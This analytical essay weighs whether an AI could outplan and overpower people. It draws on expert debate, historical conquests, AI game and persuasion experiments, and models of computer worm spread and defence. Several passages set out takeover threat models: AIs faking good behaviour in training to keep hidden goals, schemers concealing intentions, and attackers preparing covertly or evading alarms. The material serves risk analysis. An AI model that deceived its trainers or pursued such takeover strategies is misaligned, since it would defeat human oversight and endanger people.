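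The table also contains evidence for the opposite view. Among chief executives, scores rise with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. Medical schools admit students based on exam results, which may partly explain doctors' high scores.

The larger difficulty is that no Swedish conscript thought a hundred times faster than the others or worked as a thousand copies, so the data cannot show what happens to a leader who does. Barak and Edelman could answer that chaos limits any planner, however able. A commenter pointed out that this would mean people are close to the best possible performance at long-term strategy, so that even a computer the size of Jupiter could hardly improve on a human chief executive. That might be nearly true for businesses in a stable market, but it is much harder to believe of a conflict in which one side can invent technologies that the other has never seen.

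### What Barak and Edelman later conceded

Edelman, commenting on LessWrong as benedelman, agreed that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". He said good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is very hard to find, a major source of his uncertainty about the whole thesis. He added that even if smarter chief executives did better, short-term AI might give human leaders the same benefit. He thought the essay should lower some people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe but could not rule catastrophe out.

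Another commenter warned that AI systems charged with defending people might join the attackers if training for short tasks accidentally gave them long-term goals. An AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to perform well in training, to keep training from changing that goal. People therefore could not tell from its good performance whether it had such a goal. Edelman found the story speculative but plausible. He replied that such goals would have to arise extremely consistently to defeat the essay's argument, because people need only some powerful AIs without them.

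By 2025 Barak, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, no longer rested his case on the limits of planning. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he expected a variety of AI models to become deeply integrated into infrastructure. If all of them suddenly acted maliciously at once, he wrote, they could do damage "quite possibly up to an extinction level event". But he thought people would see failures of growing size long before AI could do that much harm, and would have many chances to learn from them, though he did not think they would succeed by default.

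Yudkowsky and Soares reject this because they think the decisive test comes only once. Before a certain point the AI cannot kill everyone, and after that point it must never try, so nobody can safely test a method on an AI that has this ability. Barak answered that capabilities grow gradually and that methods which fail will fail visibly at smaller scales.

One participant suggested that AIs above some level of ability might be able to hide their intentions reliably, while takeover became possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the less able schemers that get caught, and would have to hope that the lessons applied to the others. The case also requires the AIs to be patient and to care about one another's success. Barak doubted that an AI would wait for a later generation to act on its behalf. The disagreement has moved from whether a deep planner could win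 to whether it would make mistakes that people could see.

### Small forces that conquered large societies

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three cases in which a small group with better tools and strategy faced a far larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec empire of several million people fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, with at most a few thousand men, seized Goa, Malacca, Hormuz and other ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

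Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large regions quickly, even when it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about them and quarrels internally. It needs better technology and more cunning than its opponents, but the advantage need not be enormous. He infers that an AI might take over the world with a smaller advantage than people usually assume.

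Disease complicates the American cases. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, after its people had driven Cortés out with heavy losses, and killed the new emperor before the Spaniards returned. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his death set off a war of succession between his sons. No such epidemic helped Afonso, whose opponents had lived with the same diseases for centuries, so disease is not necessary for conquest. But Afonso won less than Cortés and Pizarro did, because he held harbours and fortresses but did not conquer the great states of the Indian interior.

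Local allies also did much of the fighting. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs besieged the capital beside Cortés, so it is misleading to say that 500 men won. This objection partly supports and partly weakens the argument about AI. An AI with few resources would need the strategic skill of finding a society's divisions and using one side against the other. But it would also need people who had a grievance, had a reason to trust it and did not know what it would do after winning.

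The three cases are also all successes, and similar expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, and four members of the expedition survived to reach Mexico. Hernando de Soto took more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539. He died on the way, and about half of his men came back, having conquered nothing. Afonso himself failed at Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513. These expeditions had much the same weapons as the successful ones, so the weapons did not guarantee success.

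Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests sometimes happen, and the failures are compatible with that. But they matter a great deal for step 5, the claim that no human defence can succeed. A superintelligence would have a much larger advantage than Cortés did, which might make success reliable rather than occasional, but three successes with a modest advantage cannot show that it would.

The Inca case also shows how much depended on surprise. Atahualpa came to meet Pizarro apparently without having heard that Cortés had seized the ruler in Mexico, and Pizarro seized him too. By 1536 the Incas had learned to fight Spanish cavalry. They trapped relief columns in mountain passes, rolled boulders down on them and killed nearly everyone. But by then the Spaniards had allies, reinforcements and the main cities, and the rebellion failed to drive them out. An independent Inca state survived in the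 mountains until 1572.

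## Tests of machine advantage in games, forecasting and persuasion

In a game, researchers can change one side's speed or starting forces, keep everything else the same and count the wins, which they can't do with a historical conflict such as Pizarro's conquest of the Incas. Several teams have run such experiments with AI systems and strong human players, and others have matched AI against people at forecasting and persuasion.

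### Video games with the machine slowed down

StarCraft II is a war game in which both players act at the same time. Each gathers resources, builds an army and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Earlier programs for the game relied on superhuman speed, and some carried out tens of thousands of actions a minute. DeepMind removed most of that advantage from its program, AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the limits. AlphaStar could carry out at most 22 actions in any five seconds and had to move a camera around the map, as people do. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and it looked at the game only every 370 milliseconds on average. At its busiest moments it acted more slowly than its human opponents.

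In 2019 AlphaStar played StarCraft II anonymously on the public server and ranked above 99.8% of active players (DeepMind, 2019). A separate version played each of the game's three races, and the best of these was rated 6,275. Dario Wünsch, a professional who advised the project, was rated 6,334 by the same method, which implies that AlphaStar had about a 46% chance of winning a game against him. In December 2018 a less restricted version had won all ten of its games against Wünsch and another professional, though Wünsch was not playing his usual race. A prototype that had to use the game's camera then lost to the other professional. The restrictions seem to have reduced AlphaStar's clear lead over professionals to rough parity, but the versions also differed in other ways.

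More speed did not always help. In smaller training experiments, both lowering and raising the cap on actions made the program much weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster programs spent their training perfecting the control of individual units and learned fewer strategies.

OpenAI ran a similar test in Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. In 2018 it raised the reaction time of its program, OpenAI Five, from 80 to 200 milliseconds and saw no change in how the program played. OpenAI attributed the program's strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports an average reaction time of 217 milliseconds for the final version. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see in a laboratory. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0.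 It then played 7,257 games against the public in four days and won 99.4% of them, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned.

OpenAI Five had human-like reflexes, but the match was still unequal. At every step it received everything its team could see, while a person has to click around the map to find the same information. The rules also allowed only 17 of the game's usual 117 characters.

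The program's planning improved during training. Early versions risked everything on large group fights, so they either won quickly or fell behind and lost slowly. In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost to two professional sides at the game's world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* (2018) describes "high-level strategic pushes" by the human players before one of the losses. Between October 2018 and April 2019 the program won all twelve of its major games against professional teams. Berner and colleagues also found that it won more often if they extended its training horizon, the period over which future rewards count, beyond three minutes. The gains shrank as the horizon grew towards twelve minutes.

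The program could still lose from a bad start. OpenAI (2018) reported that earlier in August 2018 the program won its match against a team of very strong players but lost the third game, in which the audience had deliberately chosen bad characters for it.

### Chess without a rook

Chess gives a more exact measure of a bad start, because one player can give odds by starting without a piece. Since 2024, volunteers from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, have run programs on the website Lichess that give odds to anyone who wants a game. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will play perfectly, which is little help when perfect play would beat it. The odds programs were trained with a model of how people play, as *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains, and they look for positions where people make mistakes.

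Most of the results below come from grandmaster Larry Kaufman's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), both published by Leela Chess Zero. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* is the source for the games of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players.

| Leela starts without | Human's time | Opponents | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
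| A knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2,714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players to international masters, average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen (opponent lacks a knight) | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | Lost 14–20 |
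| A queen | Bullet (a minute or two) | Nakamura | Drew |

Leela moved at blitz speed throughout, so the two larger samples of rook games show how much extra thinking time helps a person. Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in the fast games and 2,321 in the slow ones. Kaufman puts the difference in human play at about 600 rating points. Over a 60-move game, the slow limit gives a person 120 minutes and the fast one five, so having 24 times as long to think adds about 600 points, or roughly 130 for each doubling. By the Elo formula, a player 600 points ahead scores about 97%.

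That figure is probably a little high. Twelve of the 17 people who played the slow rook games were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. If these players were, Leela performed above 2,321 in those games. The usual estimate of the gap between the two time limits is about 500 points.

Kaufman also estimates that a person must be rated about 2,400 to break even in a slow game against Leela without a rook, and about 2,600 if it lacks a knight instead. Cutting the human's time from two hours to five minutes helps Leela about three times as much as that 200-point difference.

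Even with two hours, people found it hard to use their extra rook. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by the engine Stockfish, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Leela kept positions so complicated that the losing players eventually missed something.

The games Leela played without its queen show how much a little extra time can matter. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who beat Leela over 30 games. At three minutes a game, Leela scored more than 86% against the strongest entrants, so he allowed an extra second a move, or about 70 seconds over 70 moves. Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points, partly because the players had gained experience by then. Xiong won the prize after masters and grandmasters had played more than 400 games at the new limit.

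People who beat Leela usually do it by exchanging pieces. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, and beat Leela after several tries when it played without its bishops and knights. The commenter kept every piece defended and traded whenever possible. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, it had so few moves that a beginner could check each one for danger. A material advantage therefore offsets better planning most reliably when the side with more material can use it to leave the better planner with few options.

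People also need a larger advantage than they used to. In its first months, the version that plays without a queen against an opponent without a knight had a Lichess rating of about 2,250 in games of moderate length, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Two years later, Kaufman put its rating at about 2,800 in blitz. The time limits differ, so the two ratings are not strictly comparable, but the gain is too large for that difference alone to explain.

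### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A program can be far better than any person and still have a weakness that a person can exploit. Vinyals and colleagues warn that their anonymous matches did not test how AlphaStar would do against people who had studied it. OpenAI opened its program to the public partly to look for such weaknesses, and 29 of the 3,193 teams that played it won at least once.

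In Go, Wang and colleagues found a much larger weakness by training a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This attacker plays badly enough that amateurs can beat it. But it lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late. The attacker could win even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers learned the technique and, without a computer's help, beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

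KataGo's developers tried to repair the program by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the repaired program. The developers added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the next version, even though that version searched 65,536 positions a move. The repairs made the attacks less reliable but did not stop them. Each new attack used a slightly different shape, and a human could easily handle all of them.

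This is good evidence that deep planning does not guarantee victory, but the researchers had an advantage that people in a real conflict might lack. Their attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. An AI's developers have copies of it and could search for weaknesses before a conflict, but only in the version they have. The result also weakens the case for defending people with AI tools, as Barak and Edelman suggest. KataGo was the defender here, and its developers kept fixing one version of the weakness while the attackers found another.

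### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests test how well entrants predict elections, wars and laws. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on the institute's own questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

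The win may be due more to speed than to judgement. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter essay by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that an AI can do a week's research in half an hour and work out in detail what a person would have to guess. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The essay also calls the tournament wins "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

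An AI that matched the best human forecasters would still predict much further ahead than ordinary forecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. This fivefold difference is some evidence against the argument from chaos that skill adds little to how far ahead anyone can predict. However, an AI that only matched superforecasters would predict no further ahead than a government that employs them.

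A forecasting contest might ask whether a party will win an election, but a strategist also has to answer a harder, conditional question: what will happen if the party wins, or if someone makes sure that it loses? Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the AIs were still behind the best superforecasters.

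Forecasting also involves deciding which questions to ask. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions about the future. The Metaculus Cup does not test this ability, because its organisers supply the questions.

Prediction markets, where people bet against one another, come closer to a contest with opponents who react. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, though with so many people trading, some of the best returns will be due partly to luck. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, started with $100,000 and gained 6% between June and September.

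### Persuading people, quickly and slowly

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade 6,923 people in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in opinion with that of a control group who had chatted about something neutral.

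The 56 human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier chats.

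| Persuader | Gain in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 14 |

The AI normally answered in less than a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI wait as long and write as little as a debater, it lost its whole advantage over the best people, the coached debaters. The Dota 2 AI, by contrast, kept its strength at a human reaction time. The lost advantage suggests the persuasion AI was winning through volume rather than a deeper understanding of the person it was talking to. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a chat and the slowed one about 12. The number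 of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. An attacker who needs lasting public support would therefore have to keep talking to people, but the fading offers little protection against fraud that needs only a single payment or signature.

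The participants were paid volunteers who expected to talk to a stranger and had no reason to be suspicious. A bank employee or an officer on duty has rules about whom to believe and may have to check a request with a colleague, which nobody in these experiments could do.

### Where a game differs from a real conflict

The chess engine Leela can make up for a missing rook only through moves on the board. An AI outside a game could buy resources or pay people to hinder its opponents, and so make up a poor starting position while people still thought they were ahead. Chess players also know that a game has begun and can see the whole board. In StarCraft, much of the map is hidden, but each side still knows that it has an enemy and what that enemy could build. People facing an AI that prepared in secret might not know that they had an enemy or what it could do.

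Also, nobody can estimate how much people's head start over a superintelligence would help them, the way Kaufman can estimate the effect of a missing rook in chess.

Some differences between games and a real takeover attempt favour people. A game gives a program a clear score and as many practice rounds as its developers can pay for. OpenAI Five lost to strong human teams in August 2018 but, after more training, beat the world champions eight months later. An AI exposed by a failed takeover might not get to train more and try again.

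## What models say about delay and preparation

In chess and Dota 2 both sides start at the same moment, so the results can't reveal what a defender loses by starting late. For threats that spread by copying themselves, the loss is easy to calculate. Infectious diseases do this, and so do computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network without help from a person. Early in an outbreak each case produces new cases at a steady rate, so the total doubles at regular intervals. If the doubling time is *d*, waiting for a time *D* multiplies the outbreak by

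$$2^{D/d}$$

How much an exponentially growing threat spreads during a delay depends on how many times it doubles in that time. COVID-19 cases doubled every three days on average in Europe before restrictions, according to *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021). At that rate, a week's delay multiplies the number of cases by 2 to the power 7/3, or about 5. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. A one-minute delay at that rate multiplies the number of infected machines by about 130, far more than a week's delay multiplies COVID-19 cases.

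Delay also weakens any policy that adjusts as it goes. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* (2023) describes a simulated epidemic in which officials tighten or relax restrictions according to the latest case counts. When the counts were 2 days old instead of 14, total cases were 80% lower and restrictions were slightly looser on average. Adjusting the policy's settings cannot fully make up for old data.

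### Why patching slows a worm

Exponential growth can't last, because a worm runs out of machines to infect. Let *i* be the infected share of the vulnerable machines. Its growth follows the logistic equation, which epidemiologists also use for diseases:

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta\, i\,(1-i)$$

Here β is the rate at which one infected machine finds and infects others at the start. The factor (1 − *i*) shrinks as more of its attempts land on machines that already have the worm. A worm that picks internet addresses at random, and sends *r* probes a second, has

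$$\beta = \frac{rN}{2^{32}}$$

where *N* is the number of vulnerable machines and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses. The early doubling time is 0.69/β.

Course slides from ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley, give an example of how patching slows a computer worm. If each infected machine scans 250 addresses an hour and 2% of addresses have a vulnerable server, it finds five of them an hour. If administrators patch half of those servers, it finds 2.5 an hour, so the number of infections takes twice as long to double. Patching half also halves the total number of infections, since in this model the worm eventually reaches every server that is still vulnerable.

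The Code Red worm spread on 19 July 2001, shut itself off at midnight by design, and started again on 1 August with the same code. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the logistic equation to both outbreaks. In July each infected server found about 1.8 others an hour, and in August about 0.7. They inferred that administrators had fixed slightly more than half the vulnerable servers in the eleven days between, so patches that came too late for the July outbreak slowed the August one.

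Inferring the number of servers from the rate depends on the model, so the two rates alone don't confirm the model. Staniford's message *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (2001), posted on the evening of the second outbreak, provides better evidence. He reported that he had estimated the growth rate before the worm showed any sign of running out of targets, and had used it to predict roughly when the spread would level off and how many machines the worm would reach compared with July.

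### Buying three hours against Slammer

Suppose a human team needs three hours to notice a worm, work out how to recognise it and persuade networks to block it. How many of the roughly 75,000 machines vulnerable to Slammer would administrators have had to patch beforehand for the team to block it in time?

If the worm starts from one machine and *n* machines remain vulnerable, it infects half of them after about log₂(*n*) doublings, each taking 8.5 seconds × 75,000/*n*. For this to take three hours, *n* must be about 530, so about 99.3% of the 75,000 machines would have to be protected.

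| Share patched beforehand | Machines still vulnerable | Doubling time | Time until half of them have the worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 50% | 37,500 | 17 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
| 90% | 7,500 | 85 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 750 | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| 99.3% | 525 | 20 minutes | 3 hours |
| 99.9% | 75 | 2.4 hours | 15 hours |

The share of machines that must be patched changes little under different assumptions. It falls to 99.0% if we count until the worm has reached 90% of the remaining machines instead of half. Moore and Paxson's team also give an infection rate of seven machines a minute, which in this model means a doubling time of 5.9 seconds instead of 8.5 and raises the share to 99.5%. The number of machines infected at the start matters more, because an attacker who began with 16 would skip four doublings, which take 80 of the 180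 minutes when 99.3% of machines are patched.

The simple model predicts that Slammer would reach 90% of its targets in under three minutes, but the real worm took up to ten because its own traffic clogged the network. This congestion would hardly matter in the patched case, where about 525 machines sending 4,000 scans a second each would produce about 2 million scans a second, compared with the real outbreak's peak of 55 million.

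A patching rate of 99.3% is very hard to reach voluntarily. Microsoft released the patch for Slammer's flaw about six months before the worm appeared, yet many machines were still unpatched. But a defender who reached that rate would have little need for the three hours, since more than 74,000 of the 75,000 machines would be safe even if the team never responded.

In the early phase, doubling *d* helps exactly as much as halving *D*, because the size of the outbreak depends only on the ratio between them. After that, the two are no longer equivalent. Preparation changes the rate of growth, while a faster reaction only interrupts it sooner. Cutting the response to Slammer from an hour to half an hour would have saved nothing, since the worm had finished within minutes. Patching half the machines beforehand would have spared 37,500 of them, however slow the response was.

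### Protection that slows, and protection that stops

Some defences leave the flaw in place but make each attack likely to fail. For example, an operating system can arrange its memory differently on every machine, so that an attacker has to guess the layout. *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (Brumley, Liu and colleagues, 2005) models this with the same equation, but with a growth rate of *p*β, where *p* is the probability that each attempt succeeds. To delay Slammer's halfway point by three hours, *p* would have to be about 1 in 78.

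That sounds easier than patching 99.3% of machines, but all 75,000 would still be vulnerable, and the worm would eventually reach them. This kind of protection is useful if another defence arrives during the delay. Brumley and colleagues concluded that the most promising defence combines it with filters that computers generate and distribute automatically once an outbreak starts. Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues (2004) reached a similar conclusion in *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, using simulations of a network with 1,000 ordinary machines. Limiting how many new connections each machine could make slowed fast worms and gave neighbouring networks time to exchange warnings. In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005) describe how the outcome with automatic warnings depends on the relative speeds of the worm, the alert and the patch.

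Diseases offer the defender something that the worm model does not. An infected machine in the model goes on spreading the worm for ever, so patching slows the outbreak but never quite stops it. People recover or die, and each of them infects others only for a while. If one case infects *R*₀ others when nobody has any protection, an outbreak shrinks once people prevent more than

$$1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

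of all transmission. That is half for an *R*₀ of 2 and three quarters for an *R*₀ of 4. A vaccine that gets a population past the threshold before the disease arrives leaves nothing to react to. Pellis and colleagues warn against relying on *R*₀ alone, because it gives the share of transmission to prevent but not how quickly people have to prevent it.

Which machines get patched also matters. The mathematician Jennifer Chayes modelled worm outbreaks on computer networks and, as Science News reported, found that patching the neighbours of infected machines comes too late and would take an absurd number of patches to remove all risk of an epidemic. Patching the best-connected machines, whether or not the worm was near them, controlled outbreaks with far fewer patches.

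### Internet Quarantine

The most thorough attempt to work out how fast a reaction has to be is *Internet Quarantine* (2003), by Moore, Shannon and colleagues. They set aside the question of how to detect a worm and asked how well any system for blocking one could work. They described such a system by three parameters:

- Reaction time runs from the infection to the moment the blocks take effect, and includes detecting it and telling everyone who takes part.
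- The containment method is either blocking addresses, which means refusing all traffic from machines known to have the worm, or blocking content, which means refusing any message that matches the worm's code.
- Deployment is the set of networks that do the blocking.

They then simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second. They ran each case at least 100 times and judged a defence by the damage that 95% of the runs stayed below, because a few lucky hits early on can make one outbreak much faster than average. They measured the damage after 24 hours, which they considered a fair minimum for specialists to produce a cure. In the first simulations, every machine took part in the defence and received each warning at once.

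| Probes a second | Limit on infection after a day | Time to react when blocking addresses | Time to react when blocking content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% of machines | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10 | 10% of machines | 25 minutes | 3 hours |
| 100 | 10% of machines | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |

The figures in the middle row come from the team's slides of March 2002, which CAIDA, an internet measurement centre in San Diego, published.

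The 20-minute limit follows from the formula for β. With 360,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, a machine that sends 10 probes a second takes about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. If the system blocks every infected machine sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out, as a disease does when *R*₀ is below 1. If administrators had patched half the vulnerable machines beforehand, the defenders would have twice as long, 40 minutes. Blocking content allows more time because a single description of the worm stops every copy at once, so the defenders only have to act before infections start to rise steeply.

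The simulated worm doubled every 14 minutes, against about 23 minutes in Staniford's fit to the July outbreak, so the limits are probably stricter than Code Red itself required. Slammer spread much faster. Since only the product of *r* and *N* matters, its 75,000 machines sending 4,000 scans a second each were equivalent to 360,000 machines sending about 830 each. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm sending 1,000 probes a second leaves two minutes to react, even for a system that blocks content everywhere.

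Few defences are deployed everywhere, and the study's most discouraging results are for partial deployment. When three quarters of customer networks blocked the Code Red-like worm after a two-hour reaction time, it still reached more than a quarter of all vulnerable machines. When the 40 best-connected internet providers blocked it instead, it reached less than 5%, because most traffic passes through them. But against a worm sending 100 probes a second, even the top 100 providers could not keep infection below 18%, however quickly they reacted. They covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the remaining 0.3%. Coverage therefore limits how well defenders can contain a fast enough attacker, and many organisations have to agree on that coverage in advance.

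In their slides *Fundamental Limits on Blocking Self-Propagating Code* (2002), Moore and colleagues were more hopeful about filters that networks install after someone finds a flaw but before any worm exists to exploit it. Such filters have a reaction time of zero, and the researchers thought this approach "could be highly successful".

### A threat that changes when people block it

In all these models, the worm behaves the same way throughout. Staniford could forecast the August outbreak from its first hours because every copy of Code Red followed the same fixed instructions. Such a forecast would not work against an adaptive opponent, which could change both *D* and *d*.

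*Internet Quarantine* considers, in a footnote, a worm that rewrites itself with each copy. No single description would match every copy, and in the extreme case blocking content would work no better than blocking addresses. By the paper's figures, the time available to react to a worm sending 10 probes a second would then fall from three hours to 25 minutes. Porras and colleagues observe that a worm designed with knowledge of the alarm's settings could avoid setting it off, which would further delay any response.

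The patching calculation has the same weakness. It assumes a fixed number of vulnerable machines, but that number applies to only one flaw. If 99.3% of machines had the patch, an attacker could look for a different flaw, which might be unpatched on every machine, and the doubling time would drop from 20 minutes back to seconds. Against such an attacker, protections that work whatever the flaw, such as random memory layouts or limits on new connections, are more useful than they appear in the table, and any single patch is less useful.

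The growth formulas also apply only to threats that spread openly. If an AI prepared covertly, as in Bostrom's takeover scenario, defenders would see no growth to interrupt, and patches would help only if they had already closed the flaws it used to get in.

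## Computer worms that outran human responders

Between 2001 and 2017, four fast-spreading computer worms caused some of the most damaging outbreaks on record. Before each main outbreak began, Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited.

| Worm | Main outbreak | How long the patch had been out | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 19 July 2001 | About three weeks | 359,000 machines in under 14 hours |
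| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | About six months | At least 75,000 machines, most of them within 10 minutes |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | About two months | More than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | About three months | Billions of dollars of damage, mostly in Ukraine |

People had about 40 times as long to prepare for Code Red as they had to react to it, and about 26,000 times as long for Slammer.

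### Code Red and the owners who did not act

Specialists quickly understood the Code Red worm, whose first version appeared on 12 July 2001. Engineers at the security firm eEye received records of its attacks the next day and worked through the night to analyze it. That version spread slowly because every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. A variant without this weakness appeared on the morning of 19 July and infected more than 2,000 machines a minute at its peak.

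Most accounts of Code Red give a doubling time of 37 minutes, though Staniford's fit to the July outbreak implies about 23. At 37 minutes, the number of infected machines roughly triples every hour, which is slow enough for an alert team to do something useful. But eEye's engineers could not patch other people's computers, and the response broke down at the last step, when hundreds of thousands of owners had to act.

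In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy measured how quickly owners patched their infected machines. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, they picked 10,000 of the infected addresses at random and checked whether the machines now had the patch. The news media gave unprecedented coverage to the worm's expected return on 1 August, but the patched share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day in the last week of July. At that pace, patching the rest would have taken about six more weeks. After the worm returned, the share rose from 32% to 64%.

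Staniford and his co-authors estimated that owners had fixed more than half the servers by the start of August, well above the survey's 32%. The two figures measure different things. Some owners had probably switched their servers off, and some internet providers blocked web traffic to and from their customers. Both would slow the worm without adding to the count of patched machines.

Warnings also reached some countries better than others. By 14 August, owners had patched about 60% of the infected machines in the United States and 66% in Britain, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. South Korea had more infected machines than any country except the United States. Moore and colleagues thought information about such threats needed to spread better outside the English-speaking world.

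### Slammer and the fifteen-minute forecast

Staniford and colleagues used data from Code Red to study how much faster a worm could spread. In August 2002 they presented a design for a "Warhol worm", named after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame. It would attack most vulnerable machines in well under an hour, "possibly less than 15 minutes". The networking columnist Scott Bradner recalled some scepticism about the forecast, but in *Doing better than Andy* (2003) he wrote that events had shown it to be too cautious.

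Slammer appeared five months after the forecast, shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday, about half past midnight in New York. Its traffic peaked within three minutes. Many network operators had recognised it and begun blocking it within an hour, which was fast for a weekend.

The blocking cut the flood of useless traffic from infected machines, but according to Moore and colleagues it did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine. Moore, Paxson and colleagues later wrote in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that Slammer spread so fast that "human response was ineffective".

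Several things helped the defenders. Slammer's traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed, so operators could block it with little disruption. If the worm had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic might have done more harm than the worm did. Slammer's author had also made programming mistakes and included nothing destructive. The cancelled flights, dead cash machines and failed terminals at an American emergency call centre were side effects of overloaded networks.

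Slammer would have been harder to deal with if it had been quieter. Moore and colleagues estimated that if it had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. In their 2002 forecast, Staniford and colleagues described a similar worm that spreads slowly in a way that is hard to detect, and thought it could arguably take over more than 10 million machines. An attacker can therefore beat the defenders' decision cycle without being faster, by keeping them from noticing the attack and starting to respond.

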